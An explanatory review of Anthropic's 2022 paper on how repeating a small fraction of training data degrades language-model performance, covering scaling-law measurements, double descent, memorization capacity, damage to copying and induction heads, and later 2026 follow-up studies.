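# Anthropic's 2022 paper "Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data"

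## What the paper tested and how much damage it found

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model can perform like one half its size if a tiny part of its training text is repeated about a hundred times. The team trained a large family of models on text that was mostly free of repeats. All 18 authors were then at Anthropic, and they posted the paper to arXiv on 21 May 2022. Danny Hernandez led the project and did most of the experiments. Two of his co-authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led earlier research on scaling laws, which describe how performance grows with model size. Another, Chris Olah, ran the interpretability team, which studies how trained models work internally.

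Text gets repeated in training data both by accident and by design. The web holds many copies of the same sentences, paragraphs and documents, and deduplication software misses some of them. Developers also repeat sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, to give them more weight. Earlier researchers had found that repetition can hurt models, and Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know how much, at what levels of repetition, and why. These questions have become more pressing because the stock of public text written by people grows more slowly than the training sets that larger models call for, so developers repeat more of it, according to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that even aggressively filtered collections keep near-copies and pages built from the same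 template.

### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

The language models in the paper predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one; the paper's encoding splits the surname Dursley into three tokens (D, urs, ley). A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so an 800M model has 800 million of them.

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. For each token, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Test loss is the average of these values over many tokens, in units called nats. Lower is better. A probability of 100% for the correct token scores 0, and a probability of 13.5% scores 2.0. A low test loss does not guarantee good results on practical tasks, which Hernandez and colleagues did not measure.

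An epoch is one complete pass over a body of text. In the main experiments, the models trained on most of the text for one epoch and on a small subset, the repeated pool, for many. The repeat count is the number of epochs on that pool.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts test loss from quantities such as model size or the amount of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data is plentiful, the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters follows a power law:

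$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the encoding. The exponent is very small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, which means that a model has to double in size to bring its loss down by 5%. Read the other way round, a rise in loss of about 5% wipes out the benefit of half the parameters. This is why repetition can look harmless on a plot of test loss and alarming once someone translates it into model size.

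### The training runs

All the models were decoder-only transformers, the standard design for generating text, which predicts each token from only the tokens before it. Hernandez and colleagues took their settings from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), whose models could take in 8,192 tokens at once. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from a collection of 400 billion. The collection was 55% heavily filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive and 32% internet books, with the rest from smaller sources such as Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It held four times as much text as any run needed, so the only repeated text was what the researchers repeated deliberately, apart from copies already in the collection.

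Hernandez and colleagues introduced repetition by drawing a random sample of the collection, the repeated pool, and mixing many copies of it with text that appeared once. Because the sample was random, the pool was on average as well written as the rest, so a difference in test loss could not come from a difference in quality. But this means the experiment does not directly cover a developer who repeats Wikipedia because it is good. They thought it plausible that their results would carry over to that case, but did not test it. For the test set, they held back another portion of the collection that contained nothing from the repeated pool.

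Across training runs, model size varied by about three orders of magnitude and the size of the repeated pool by two and a half. The repeated share is the fraction of all training tokens that come from the pool, counting every copy. It ranged from 1% to 90%, but stayed at 10% in the main experiment.

When the repeated share of training is fixed, a smaller pool of repeated text means more repeats. In the headline case, the pool is 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. Repeating it 100 times produces 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the run, and the other 90 billion tokens appear once each. A pool of 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times would fill the same tenth, as would a billion tokens repeated 10 times. The "small fraction" in the abstract is 0.1% of the data when counted as distinct text, but its copies make up 10% of the training tokens, and both figures matter equally for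 judging how surprising the result is.

Giving every model the same number of tokens was common. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. But shortly before the Anthropic paper came out, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, requires more tokens for larger models, roughly 20 per parameter. Hernandez and colleagues had already trained their models by then, and they list this first among the paper's limitations. Their 800M model got 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the Chinchilla ratio.

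### How much performance the models lost

Hernandez and colleagues measured the damage by asking how large a model trained without added repetition would have to be to reach the same test loss as the damaged model. They trained control models of different sizes on unrepeated text, fitted a power law to their losses, and used it to convert a damaged model's loss into a number of parameters, called its effective size. Dividing the effective size by the real size gives a multiplier, where 0.5 means that the model performs like one half as large.

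When repeated data made up 10% of the training data, the 800M model did worst at roughly 100 repeats, where its effective size fell by a factor of about two. Hernandez and colleagues put the effective size at 400M in the abstract, but in the body they write that the model's loss was nearly as high as their 340M model's, which suggests a somewhat larger drop. Both figures can be right, since "nearly as high" leaves the effective size a little above 340M. The position of the peak is also approximate, because each curve has only six measured repeat counts and the true worst case could lie between two of them.

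That is far more than the model would lose if the repeated tenth of its data, ten billion tokens, had been missing. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, under which a tenth less text raises the loss by about 1%. They fitted it for large models on limited data, so it is only a rough guide here, but 1% is well below the roughly 5% increase that comes from halving a model.

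The damage depended on both the repeat count and the model size. Repeating a larger pool a few times did little damage, as did repeating a very small pool many times. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10M to 100M parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a 1B model performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, models below 100M parameters stayed close to the scaling law, and the dip in performance was centred on about 1B. A repeat count that is safe for a small model can therefore harm a model ten times as large, and a developer who tests a data mixture on small models first could miss the problem.

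The damage also grew steeply with the repeated share. The figures below are for the worst repeat count at each share.

| Repeated share | Tokens that appear once | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 billion | at most 1.15-fold |
| 10% | 90 billion | about 2-fold (800M model) |
| 50% | 50 billion | 10-fold (800M model) |
| 90% | 10 billion | 73-fold |

Some of the drop in the last two rows probably has a duller cause than repetition as such. A run with a 90% share has only 10 billion tokens of other text to learn from, against 100 billion for the control models. The 10% runs are the cleaner evidence, because there the shortage of fresh text is slight. (At 1% the results were so noisy that Hernandez and colleagues left them out of their fits.)

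The main pattern has since held up under more modern conditions. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept the repeated share at 10% but scaled the number of tokens with model size, using six models from 34M to 344M parameters. Test loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in matching runs without repetition. They measured the damage in wasted compute instead of effective model size, which they consider outdated because developers now budget in compute rather than parameters. The peak appears with either measure.

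### Two kinds of double descent

Hernandez and colleagues describe their central finding as "double descent", a term from earlier work in machine learning. Classical statistics suggests that as a model gets more complex, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in its training set. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that in many neural networks the error then falls a second time. When they trained image classifiers of increasing width on pictures with some deliberately wrong labels, the test error fell, rose and fell again. The same happened when they kept the network fixed and trained it for longer. The error peaked where the network could only just fit its training data. In milder cases, such as some runs with clean labels, the error plateaued instead of peaking.

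In the Anthropic paper, "double descent" refers both to a pattern across many training runs and to a pattern within a single run. The 800M-parameter result is a pattern across runs. Each point on the plot is a finished model, and the final test loss is low for few repeats, high at around 100, and lower again for very many. This pattern can occur even if no single model's loss rose during training.

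Nakkiran and colleagues observed a rise during training when they trained a fixed network for longer, and Hernandez and colleagues found one in their most extreme setting. When 90% of an 800M-parameter model's training tokens came from the repeated pool, with a repeat count somewhere between 100 and 10,000, test loss fell, rose in the middle of the run, and then fell again. At 50%, the rise disappeared, and the loss of the worst-affected models stopped improving for a long stretch before falling again.

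Hernandez and colleagues hold that the same process drives the damage at a 10% share. This is an inference, because the learning curves they present for it come from the 50% and 90% runs, not the main experiment. It is reasonable because the plateau at 50% resembles the milder cases in the image experiments, and the damage at 10% begins at the model sizes where the loss on the repeated pool drops towards zero, as double descent theory would predict. If the inference is right, the measured damage also depends on when training stops. A run that ends at 100 billion tokens may end on the plateau, and Hernandez and colleagues expected training past the plateau to undo part of the harm.

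### Results on Python code

To test whether the effect was specific to ordinary prose, the researchers repeated the experiment with models trained on Python code, with repeated data making up 50% of training. Again, an intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, and the harmful range shifted with model size. However, the pattern was noisier and had a somewhat different shape. One likely reason is that the Python data contained extra repetition. Only 45 billion tokens of Python were available for a run of about 100 billion, so even the half of the data meant to be unrepeated appeared about twice. Programmers also often copy and paste code, and whole projects exist in many slightly different versions. The Python results make it less likely that the effect is limited to one dataset, but they are a poor guide to the exact repeat counts that cause it.

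Hernandez and colleagues also tested their text models on Python to see how well they handled material unlike most of their training data. When a small share of the training data was repeated, the models did not do disproportionately worse on code than on prose, but at shares of 50% and 90% they did, with average multipliers of 0.84 and 0.75. These multipliers must measure only the extra decline on code, beyond the general decline, because the same shares had already cut effective size on ordinary text by factors of 10 and 73. The extra decline is small by comparison, and the individual measurements varied so widely that the researchers had to average over all model sizes to get a figure.

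## Why the damage peaks at a middling number of repeats

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from memorization, in which a model stores training text instead of learning patterns that help on new text. On this view, the damage depends on the size of the repeated pool. If 5% of the data appears twice, there is too much text to store, and the model sees each passage too rarely to memorize it. If 0.01% of the data appears 1,000 times, the model memorizes it, but the pool is so small that storing it takes very little of the model's capacity. They suggested that performance is worst between these cases, where the model can memorize the pool but must use much of its capacity to do so.

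This fits the finding that the damage begins at the model sizes where loss on the repeated pool approaches zero, since those models have only just become able to memorize it. But although a loss near zero shows that a model has memorized the pool, it doesn't measure how much of the model's capacity that took.

### The incentive to memorize

Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, counting every copy. Hernandez and colleagues used this to explain why training might accept what looks like a bad trade. Their argument starts from round numbers: an 800M model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a 400M model about 2.2, and fully memorized text has a loss of 0. Suppose that memorizing a pool with a 10% share leaves the 800M model only as good as a 400M model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

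$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly below the 2.0 it would have without memorizing anything. The training loss has improved even though the model has become worse at all the other text, and test loss measures only the other text.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for any repeated share $f$. Let $L$ be the loss without memorization and $\delta$ the amount by which memorizing raises the loss on the rest of the text. Memorizing pays if $(1-f)(L+\delta) < L$, or

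$$\delta < \frac{fL}{1-f}$$

With $L = 2.0$, the limit is about 0.22 nats at a 10% share and 0.06 nats at 3%. If halving a model's size raises its loss by 0.2 nats, as in the argument above, damage at these limits would reduce effective model size slightly more than twofold at 10% and about 1.25-fold at 3%. The worst measured reductions were about twofold at 10% and at most 1.15-fold at 3%, both just inside the limits.

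The close match is partly luck. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, halving a model's size raises the loss by only about 0.11 nats, and the limit at a 10% share becomes a fourfold reduction. At a 50% share, the limit is far above the tenfold reduction the team found. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage that training could cause, but predicts the actual amount poorly.

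The argument shows that the trade would lower the average loss, but not that the trade is necessary. A model that memorized the pool and whose loss on the other data rose by only 0.02 nats would have an average loss of 0.9 × 2.02, or 1.82, which is much better than 1.98. The arithmetic therefore assumes that memorization does much more harm than this, without explaining why memorizing 100 million tokens should halve the effective size of an 800M model.

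### How much room the pool needs

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information GPT-style models can store. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

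Neither this paper nor the Anthropic one applies that figure to the repeated pool, but we can make a rough estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 800M-parameter model can hold about 2.9 billion bits. A model that has learned the general patterns of the text still has a loss of about 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) per token, which it has to memorize. Memorizing 100 million tokens would therefore take about 0.29 billion bits, a tenth of the model's capacity rather than half.

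The estimate assumes that a figure from tiny models holds at 800M parameters, that models store prose as efficiently as random strings, and that about 100 repeats are enough to reach full efficiency. The last assumption is the weakest, because Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps to saturate their models. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, the repeated pool would fill 36% of the 800M model, which is much closer to half. Other training text can reduce efficiency further. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for the useful knowledge fell 20-fold, even at 100 exposures. In the Anthropic experiment, fresh web text outnumbered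 repeated text nine to one, though fresh web text is not junk.

So the capacity explanation could still hold for the 800M model if storage is very inefficient at around 100 repeats. It is harder to reconcile with the runs where repeated data made up 90% of training, because test loss fell again late in training while the model kept training on the same repeated data. If the memorized text had permanently used up capacity, more training should not have restored performance.

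### The boundaries of the harmful range

Hernandez and colleagues also tried to predict which repeat counts would harm a model of a given size. For each repeated share from 3% to 90%, they estimated the repeat counts on either side of the peak where the damage was half its maximum on a logarithmic scale. They then averaged over the shares and fitted a power law to each side:

$$E = kN^{\alpha}$$

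where $E$ is the repeat count and $N$ the number of parameters. The last two columns below apply the fits to the 800M model and to a model the size of GPT-3.

| Boundary | $k$ | $\alpha$ | Repeats at 800M | Repeats at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4.2 × 10⁶ | −0.56 | 43 | 2 |
| Upper | 5.1 × 10⁷ | −0.50 | 1,800 | 120 |

The paper uses the lower boundary to predict that showing a model with hundreds of billions of parameters the same data just twice could do significant harm. This prediction extrapolates more than a hundredfold from models of around 1 billion parameters. The individual curves were noisy, and a clean trend appeared only after averaging. The researchers also did not vary weight decay, dropout or other forms of regularization, any of which could move the boundaries.

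Their own main reservation was the fixed token budget, which can make large models look more fragile than they are. For runs that repeat an entire dataset, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* finds that the cost depends on

$$z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. If $U$ stays fixed, $z$ grows in proportion to model size. On the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127M model to about 4 for a 2B model. When the distinct data grew with the model, the best number on web text hardly moved. This suggests that the downward slope of the two boundaries might flatten if larger models got more tokens.

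### The same experiment with compute-optimal budgets

The slope did not disappear when Chudnovsky and colleagues ran that test. They trained models based on the Qwen3 design on FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a filtered and deduplicated collection of educational web pages. The standard budget was the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained most of the models for between a quarter and four times that long. The repeat count at the peak fell from about 1,400 for the 34M model to about 155 for the 344M model. Across all the runs, they fitted

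$$R^{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$$

This is steeper than the boundaries from 2022, but much of the difference may be because Chudnovsky and colleagues included embeddings in their parameter counts. Embeddings are the tables that convert between tokens and the vectors a model works with, and they make up most of the smallest models. The 34M model has only 4.9 million other parameters, while the 344M model has 169 million. Without embeddings, those two models alone give an exponent of about −0.62, close to the −0.50 and −0.56 of the earlier fits.

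For an 800M-parameter model, the 2026 formula predicts that the damage peaks at about 66 repeats, compared with roughly 100 in the 2022 paper. The two agree about as well as one could expect, because the 2022 figure is approximate and the prediction extrapolates to more than twice the size of the largest model trained in the 2026 work.

The formula cannot hold for very large models. With a budget of 20 tokens per parameter and a 10% share, the repeated text amounts to $2N$ tokens for a model with $N$ parameters. But the most harmful pool grows roughly as $N^{1.84}$, so at some size it would need more distinct text than the repeated share can hold. The predicted peak falls to a single appearance at about 62 billion parameters and to 0.37 at 175 billion, which is meaningless. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the formula's behavior at that scale is a sign that memorization capacity grows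 faster than compute. Their own fit doesn't quite support this, since the most harmful pool grows faster than the number of training tokens but slightly slower than compute, as compute to the power 0.93.

The peaks were broad and fairly low. Test loss rose by a median of 3.1% compared with a run without repetition, and the peak was only 0.7% to 2.7% above the higher end of its curve. Each setting was run only once, so the evidence for the peak is that the same shape recurred across 25 combinations of model size and training length.

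To turn these losses into wasted compute, the team fitted a curve to six runs without repetition:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^{5} \times C^{-0.317}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation. For each damaged model, they used the curve to find how much computation would reach the same loss without repetition. The fraction left over is the compute-equivalent loss. At the worst repeat count and the standard budget, it was 0.19 for the two smallest models, 0.21 for the next two, 0.26 for the 153M model and 0.33 for the 344M model. A rise of a few percent in test loss wastes this much because the curve is so flat. The exact values are uncertain, since six runs are barely enough to fit three constants.

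The 344M model thus did as well as a run without repeated data that used two-thirds of the compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so that run would use a model about 18% smaller and about 18% less text. This loss is milder than the halving of effective model size in the 2022 paper, though the 344M model is also less than half the size of the paper's 800M model.

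It is less clear that repetition damages larger models more. In a separate test in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, also at 20 tokens per parameter, half of the training tokens came from a pool repeated eight times. On web text, loss rose by a third less for a 1.2B model than for a 45M model. Some of the disagreement comes from the units, because offsetting a given rise in loss takes more compute where the loss curve is flatter. But eight repeats should also be closer to the point of peak damage for the larger model, and its loss still rose less. The papers differ in optimizer, repeated share and data, any of which could matter.

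The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the capacity explanation than the 800M result was. The most harmful pool held only about 50,000 tokens for the 34M model and 4.5 million for the 344M model. By the same rough estimate, storing those tokens would take about 0.3% and 1.6% of the models' capacity. Even if the models could store only 1 bit per parameter, the figures would be 1% and 6%.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the worst repeat count stayed roughly the same whether they trained a model for a quarter of the standard budget or four times it. Because the repeated share of the data was fixed, the worst pool must have been about 16 times larger in the longest runs than in the shortest. This is another problem for the storage explanation. If the damage came from filling a fixed amount of storage, the size of the worst pool should have stayed the same and the repeat count should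 have risen.

### How repetition magnifies coincidences

Chudnovsky and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the model to run out of capacity. They reproduced the peak in linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other numbers. In their setup, each example is a long list of independent random numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the whole list. The regression uses only the first $m$ numbers, so the contribution of the rest acts as random error.

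When all the examples are different, these errors mostly cancel. A hundred independent errors with a typical size of 1 add up to about 10. But a hundred copies of one example have the same hidden numbers, so their errors are identical and add up to 100. Training then gives a coincidence in that one example as much weight as a pattern found in a hundred different examples.

The formula for the expected test error makes this precise. If $n$ examples appear once and $d$ examples appear $r$ times each,

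$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{test}}] = \|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\left[1 + \mathrm{tr}\left(A^{-1}(C_u + r^2C_d)A^{-1}\right)\right], \qquad A = C_u + rC_d$$

Here $\beta_{\text{out}}$ holds the true weights of the hidden numbers, and the matrices $C_u$ and $C_d$ summarize the visible numbers in the unrepeated and repeated examples. The 1 is the error that remains because some numbers are hidden. The term $\mathrm{tr}(\ldots)$ is the extra error from mistaking coincidences for patterns. The copies count $r$ times in the fit, through $A$, but their shared errors count $r^2$ times. If the $r$ copies were $r$ different examples, both factors would be $r$.

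When the repeated share of the data is fixed, the damage peaks at a middling number of copies, because more copies mean fewer distinct repeated examples. An example copied only a few times counts for little more than an ordinary one. With very many copies, the repeated share contains only a handful of distinct examples, and fitting them exactly distorts only a few of the learner's $m$ weights.

Suppose a learner sees 100 visible numbers per example and trains on 10,000 unrepeated examples, plus enough repeated ones to make up 10% of the total. A rough calculation from the formula puts the worst case at about 11 distinct examples repeated 100 times each. These can pin down only 11 of the 100 weights, so they take up little of the learner's capacity, yet the error from coincidences is about four times what it would be without repetition. Total test error rises by only about 3%, because most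 of it comes from the hidden numbers.

In simulations, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that a larger $m$ moved the peak towards larger pools, just as the peak occurs at larger pools for larger language models. Linear regression has no layers and no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, so the peak does not require either. The team presents the regression as a toy model of one way repetition can hurt, which leaves open whether the same process causes most of the damage in language models.

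A small neural network shows more directly how memorized data can displace something useful. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, called features, into two internal values and then reconstruct them. Nearly all the features in any example were zero. The network stored individual examples when the training set was small. With a large training set, it instead represented five of the features, which helped on any example that contained them, and largely ignored the others. Test loss was worst during the transition from storing examples to representing features.

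Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced this pattern, although Jermyn's networks switched to general features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Jermyn then repeated a single example in a training set of 30,000. Nothing changed when the example appeared two or three times, but when it appeared five times, the network stored it alongside four general features and no longer represented the fifth.

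A rough count suggests why the threshold is so low. Each feature appears in about 30 of the 30,000 examples and makes up about a tenth of each one, so representing it lowers the training loss about as much as storing three whole examples. Storing an example that appears five times lowers the loss as much as storing five separate examples. The network does give up features to store repeated examples, which is the same kind of trade that Hernandez and colleagues described. But it had room for only five features, so losing one was serious. A language model has room for vastly more, and Henighan and colleagues left open whether their account of memorization applies to real models.

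## Whether repetition damages copying and induction heads

Researchers could see a repeated example replace a general feature in the toy networks, but nobody can see this as directly in a language model. Hernandez and colleagues looked for signs of it by testing whether repetition hurts copying, a skill with a fairly well understood mechanism, more than it hurts test loss. They also hoped to connect scaling laws to interpretability. The only earlier result they knew of that did this was that induction heads form early in training, just as models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text.

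### How transformers copy

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains A B … A, the head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a passage has already used the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head raises the probability of "ley" when "urs" appears again.

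Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads do this together. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. The induction head then searches for a position whose record matches the current token, finds "ley", and raises its probability. The rule works for any A and B, even in random strings of tokens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain that this takes two layers because "ley" and the second "urs" have no information in common until the earlier head has copied "urs" into the position of "ley".

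A one-layer model therefore can't form an induction head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that such models copy with skip-trigrams instead. A skip-trigram links an earlier token, the current token and the next token. If "ters" has appeared earlier and the current token is "Pot", a skip-trigram can raise the probability of "ters", but only if the model learned in training that "ters" can follow "Pot". Skip-trigrams can also favour wrong phrases, since a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" will also favour "keep … in bay".

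Hernandez and colleagues treat copying within a prompt as a sign of generalization because the procedure does not depend on what the text is about, and memorizing one passage does not help a model copy another. If memorization weakens general mechanisms, copying is a natural place to look for the damage. This reasoning applies better to induction heads than to skip-trigrams, which rely partly on a stored table of tokens that go together.

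### Tests of copying

The main test of copying used the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times in one prompt. A model that copies well should easily predict every copy after the first, so the average loss mostly measures copying. Hernandez and colleagues converted this loss into an effective model size, as they had done with test loss. When repeated data made up 3% of training, the most damaging number of repeats cut effective size by up to 3-fold on the copying test at several model sizes, but by at most 1.15-fold on ordinary test text. Repetition harmed copying more than test loss at every repeated share, and the gap was much larger for shares between 3% and 20%.

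Converting both scores into model sizes makes them comparable, but it can mislead because, if copying improves only slowly as models grow, a small rise in copying loss becomes a large drop in effective size. The researchers also had to interpolate between control models because it was not obvious how to extend the curve of copying scores.

The researchers avoided the conversion by measuring the loss separately on each successive copy of the paragraph. For most of the two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data, the loss fell over successive copies. For the most damaged model, it did not fall at all. Prompt length does not explain this, because the model also learned almost nothing from further copies of a 125-character passage, compared with 1,463 characters in the full paragraph. This is the clearest sign that copying had failed, although it comes from a very small model and a share of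 repeated data five times that of the main experiment. On ordinary test text, the same kind of model also benefited less from having more preceding text, but the damage was milder.

Hernandez and colleagues then compared the probabilities that control models and models trained on data that was 10% repeated gave to individual tokens in the paragraph. All of these models had only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers that hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

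| Layers | Correct next token | Control model | Model trained on repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ters" after "Pot", last three times | above 97% | below 4% |
| 2 | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| 2 | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| 2 | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

The last case is a form of fuzzy copying, because the name appears inside an invented word. The control model's odds on the correct token were about 500 times higher. But these are the most striking cases from one paragraph, and on some names the two-layer model trained on repeated data did slightly better than the control. Elhage and colleagues, who had used the same paragraph, warned that a single well-known passage is weak evidence of how attention heads behave in general.

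### Tests of the induction heads

Poor copying does not prove that the induction heads are damaged, so Hernandez and colleagues also measured the prefix matching score. The test text is a string of random tokens shown twice, where only the first copy can help a model predict the second. For a string of $s$ tokens, a common version of the score for one head is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

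Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of attention that the head, at token $i$ of the second copy, puts on token $i+1$ of the first copy, which is the token an induction head should copy. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention on that token.

When 3% of the training data was repeated, the prefix matching score fell on average as much as if the models had been 1.47 times smaller. The paper calls this a 2-fold reduction in one place, but its summary gives 32%, which matches 1.47. Prefix matching suffered disproportionately to test loss only when the repeated share was low, while copying also did so when the share was high. This fits poorly with the idea that weakened induction heads explain the copying failure.

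One exception was a 1.5M-parameter model trained on 50% repeated data, which could not copy paragraphs at all. Its test loss was typical of a model with 30,000 parameters, and its prefix matching score was typical of one with 2,000. Both sizes are far smaller than any model the team trained, so they indicate a severe failure but don't measure it reliably.

To locate the fault in a two-layer model, the researchers used logit attribution, which measures how much each head directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. They considered whether the induction head was working more weakly or other heads were interfering with it, and found only weak evidence for both explanations. In their discussion, they still suggest that the pressure to memorize led a skip-trigram head to replace the induction head entirely in one two-layer model. That would explain why further copies did not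 help, but the attribution analysis does not establish that it happened.

### Did memorization push the copying circuits out?

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that memorizing the repeated data disrupts copying, a general skill, and the induction heads that perform it. This conclusion holds only if memorization damages the induction heads and that damage causes the copying failure.

The one-layer models are a problem for the link between induction heads and copying, because they have no induction heads, yet repetition cut the probability they assigned to "ters" from above 97% to below 4%. Memorization might still harm whatever mechanism a model uses to copy, but then induction heads would have no special role. The peak in test loss doesn't require damaged copying either, since Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in a regression with no attention.

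Larger models can also copy better despite having fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7B models with a separate component for copying, which reproduced random sequences almost perfectly with only 4 induction heads. Ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15 and copied less well. The design differs from Anthropic's, but the result shows why a drop in either copying skill or the number of induction heads is not good evidence of a drop in the other.

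It is harder to tell whether memorization caused the damage. Memorization and the damage appeared in the same models, so something else about repeated training could have caused both. For example, the induction heads might have received less training in copying, because a model that has memorized a passage can predict its next token without copying from earlier text.

Lack of practice can make a model much worse at copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1B model while ignoring its loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens and cut accuracy at copying random sequences by 66%. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference in a shorter run. But lack of practice is unlikely to explain the Anthropic result at a 3% repeated share,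 where the model could practice copying as usual on the other 97% of tokens. Repeated text seems to interfere more actively, either by using up the model's capacity or by moving its weights in unhelpful directions.

Copying can help predict 31.7% of the tokens in ordinary text. If damaged induction heads cause much of the rise in test loss, the rise should be concentrated on those tokens. The Anthropic paper does not report the loss on them separately, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance is due to worse copying. Measuring that loss could strengthen the link between induction heads and scaling laws.

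### What the results say about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt without further training. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads are its main source, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Hernandez and colleagues wrote that their results strengthen this argument, because copying and induction heads deteriorated together. This is another correlation, and how strongly it supports the argument depends on what "in-context learning" means.

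Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Other researchers usually use the term to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. Copying helps directly with the loss-based measure, since the model has more text to copy from later on. It is less obviously useful for few-shot tasks. For example, if a prompt pairs some other countries with their capitals and ends with "Egypt", the model can't copy "Cairo" because the word isn't in the prompt.

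Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures to test the effect of disabling attention heads in 12 models of 70M to 7B parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. Heads that score high as one type also tend to score fairly high as the other, so the researchers disabled each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above 1B parameters, few-shot accuracy fell sharply when they disabled the function vector heads, but disabling the induction heads reduced it no more than disabling randomly chosen heads. On the loss-based measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345M parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

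Damaged induction heads could still affect few-shot learning indirectly. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads. In the models they tracked, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. They suggested that induction heads help models learn the more complex mechanism of function vector heads.

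The experiment by Şahin and colleagues casts doubt on how necessary that first stage is. In their model with the copying signal removed, only one head ever reached a prefix matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet across 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the model without the copying signal scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. They also found that the loss-based measure mainly tracks copying. The Anthropic results therefore support a role for induction heads in copying and in that measure, but they provide little evidence about few-shot learning, which Hernandez and colleagues did not test.

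### Why repetition can also help induction heads form

Some kinds of repetition make induction heads form sooner. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on associative recall. Each prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair as a query, and the model has to supply its partner. An induction head can solve this task. The models learned it about four times faster when the query token appeared several times within the prompt, and about twice as fast when two particular tokens were the query more often across the training examples. The researchers measured both gains on prompts without repetition.

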